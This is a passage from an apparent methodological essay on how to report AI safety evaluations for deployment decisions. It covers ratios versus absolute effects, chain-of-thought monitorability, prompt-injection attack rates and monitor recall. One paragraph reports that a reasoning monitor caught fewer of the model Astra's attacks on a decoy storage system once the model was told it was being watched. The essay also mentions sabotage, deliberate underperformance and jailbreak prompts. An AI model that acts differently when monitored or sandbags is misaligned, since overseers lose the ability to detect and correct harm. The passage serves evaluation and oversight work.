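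Ratios are also useful when the denominator is large and precisely measured. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* gives an example. After training for brevity, one version of Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning than one version of Qwen3-8B, but its g-mean² on the medical cues was only 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The absolute length of the reasoning therefore couldn't explain which model had become harder to monitor. The degree of compression, measured relative to each model's reasoning before brevity training, was a better guide and had a correlation of 0.68 with the loss of monitorability. The original reasoning was long enough that the ratio didn't have a small denominator.

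### Where absolute effects mislead

A small absolute effect can matter a lot if the outcome is severe. Suppose one prompt in 500 contains an influence like the hint, and its direct effects on the three models are the same in use as in the test. A million runs would then include about 2,000 such prompts. Even if the models wrote their reasoning as if the influence were absent, it would still directly cause about 120 extra bad answers in A, 4 in B and 600 in C. If A's bad answers are poor restaurant recommendations and B's delete customer databases, B may be the more dangerous model. Effects in percentage points don't measure how harmful the bad answers are, so the developer has to assess that separately.

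Small differences also matter when attackers can keep trying. OpenAI tested resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains malicious instructions for the model. With Astra, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This was only 3.6 percentage points, but the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. Here the ratio shows the improvement better than the difference does, though a developer would still need the 0.21% rate to estimate the remaining risk.

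An effect that a test fails to detect may still matter. If 2,000 rollouts contain no severe outcomes, the upper limit of the 95% interval for their rate is about 3 in 2,000. A rate that high would mean about 1,500 severe outcomes in a million runs.

The other limitation is that error rates in tests may not match those in ordinary use. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying such a rate by the number of users would greatly exaggerate the expected harm. The choice of test cases can also make comparisons between models unfair. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, by attacking its earlier models. It therefore expected those models to do worse on them, and part of Astra's advantage may come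 from the choice of prompts.

Filtering creates a similar problem. In the hint tests on graduate-level science questions, only about 16% of questions passed OpenAI's filter for some models. If a hint raises the rate of the hinted answer by 0.40 on those questions and has no effect on the others, its average effect over the whole dataset is 0.064. Both figures are absolute effects, but using the first to predict the hint's effect on a question picked at random from the dataset would overstate the risk about six times.

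Ordinary tasks can cause the opposite error, because they may contain too few attempts at sabotage or deliberate underperformance to show what the model would do in a rare situation or whether the monitor would catch it. When OpenAI asked Astra to attack the decoy storage system without mentioning a monitor, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack (100% recall). When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was watching, recall fell substantially, although OpenAI had not asked Astra to hide anything. The first result would therefore be too optimistic for a model that has learned about its monitor.

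### What a report should contain for a deployment decision

A developer could give most of the necessary information in a few tables. They would need to include the following:

- The probability of the outcome in all four combinations of prompt and reasoning, for each kind of hint and at several strengths.
- Signed effects with 95% intervals. Rijnhart and colleagues prefer bootstrap and similar intervals for indirect effects, because the estimates often don't follow a normal curve. An evaluator should resample whole questions, since rollouts on the same question tend to resemble each other.
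- The number of questions tested, the number excluded and the reason for each exclusion, with separate counts for weak effects and for opposing effects.
- For each environment, the number of harmful runs, how many the monitor caught, the number of harmless runs and how many it flagged. The monitor should use the same threshold as in deployment.
- Separate results for monitors that read the reasoning, the actions or both. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, extra loops hardly changed what a monitor could detect from the reasoning on three of the tasks, but significantly reduced what it could detect from the model's actions.
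- For tests of whether reasoning helps people predict a model, the accuracy without the reasoning, the accuracy with it and the highest accuracy that the model's consistency allows. If these are 70%, 80% and 88%, better reasoning could remove at most eight more points of error, and the other 12 come from the model's own inconsistency.
- An estimate of missed incidents in use, given as a range and separated by severity. If a million runs contain between 500 and 2,000 harmful ones and recall is between 70% and 90%, the monitor would miss between 50 and 600. The developer should explain where the misbehaviour rate came from and how similar the test was to real use.
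- Any ratio together with the numbers that produced it. Anwar and colleagues do this for causal importance, which rose 2.8-fold in customer support and 6.1-fold on the programming tasks. Because they also give the values in nats, readers can see that the second ratio is larger partly because the starting value was lower.
- The results that would delay or restrict the release, set before the tests begin. There should be a limit for the most dangerous environment as well as one for the expected total of missed incidents.
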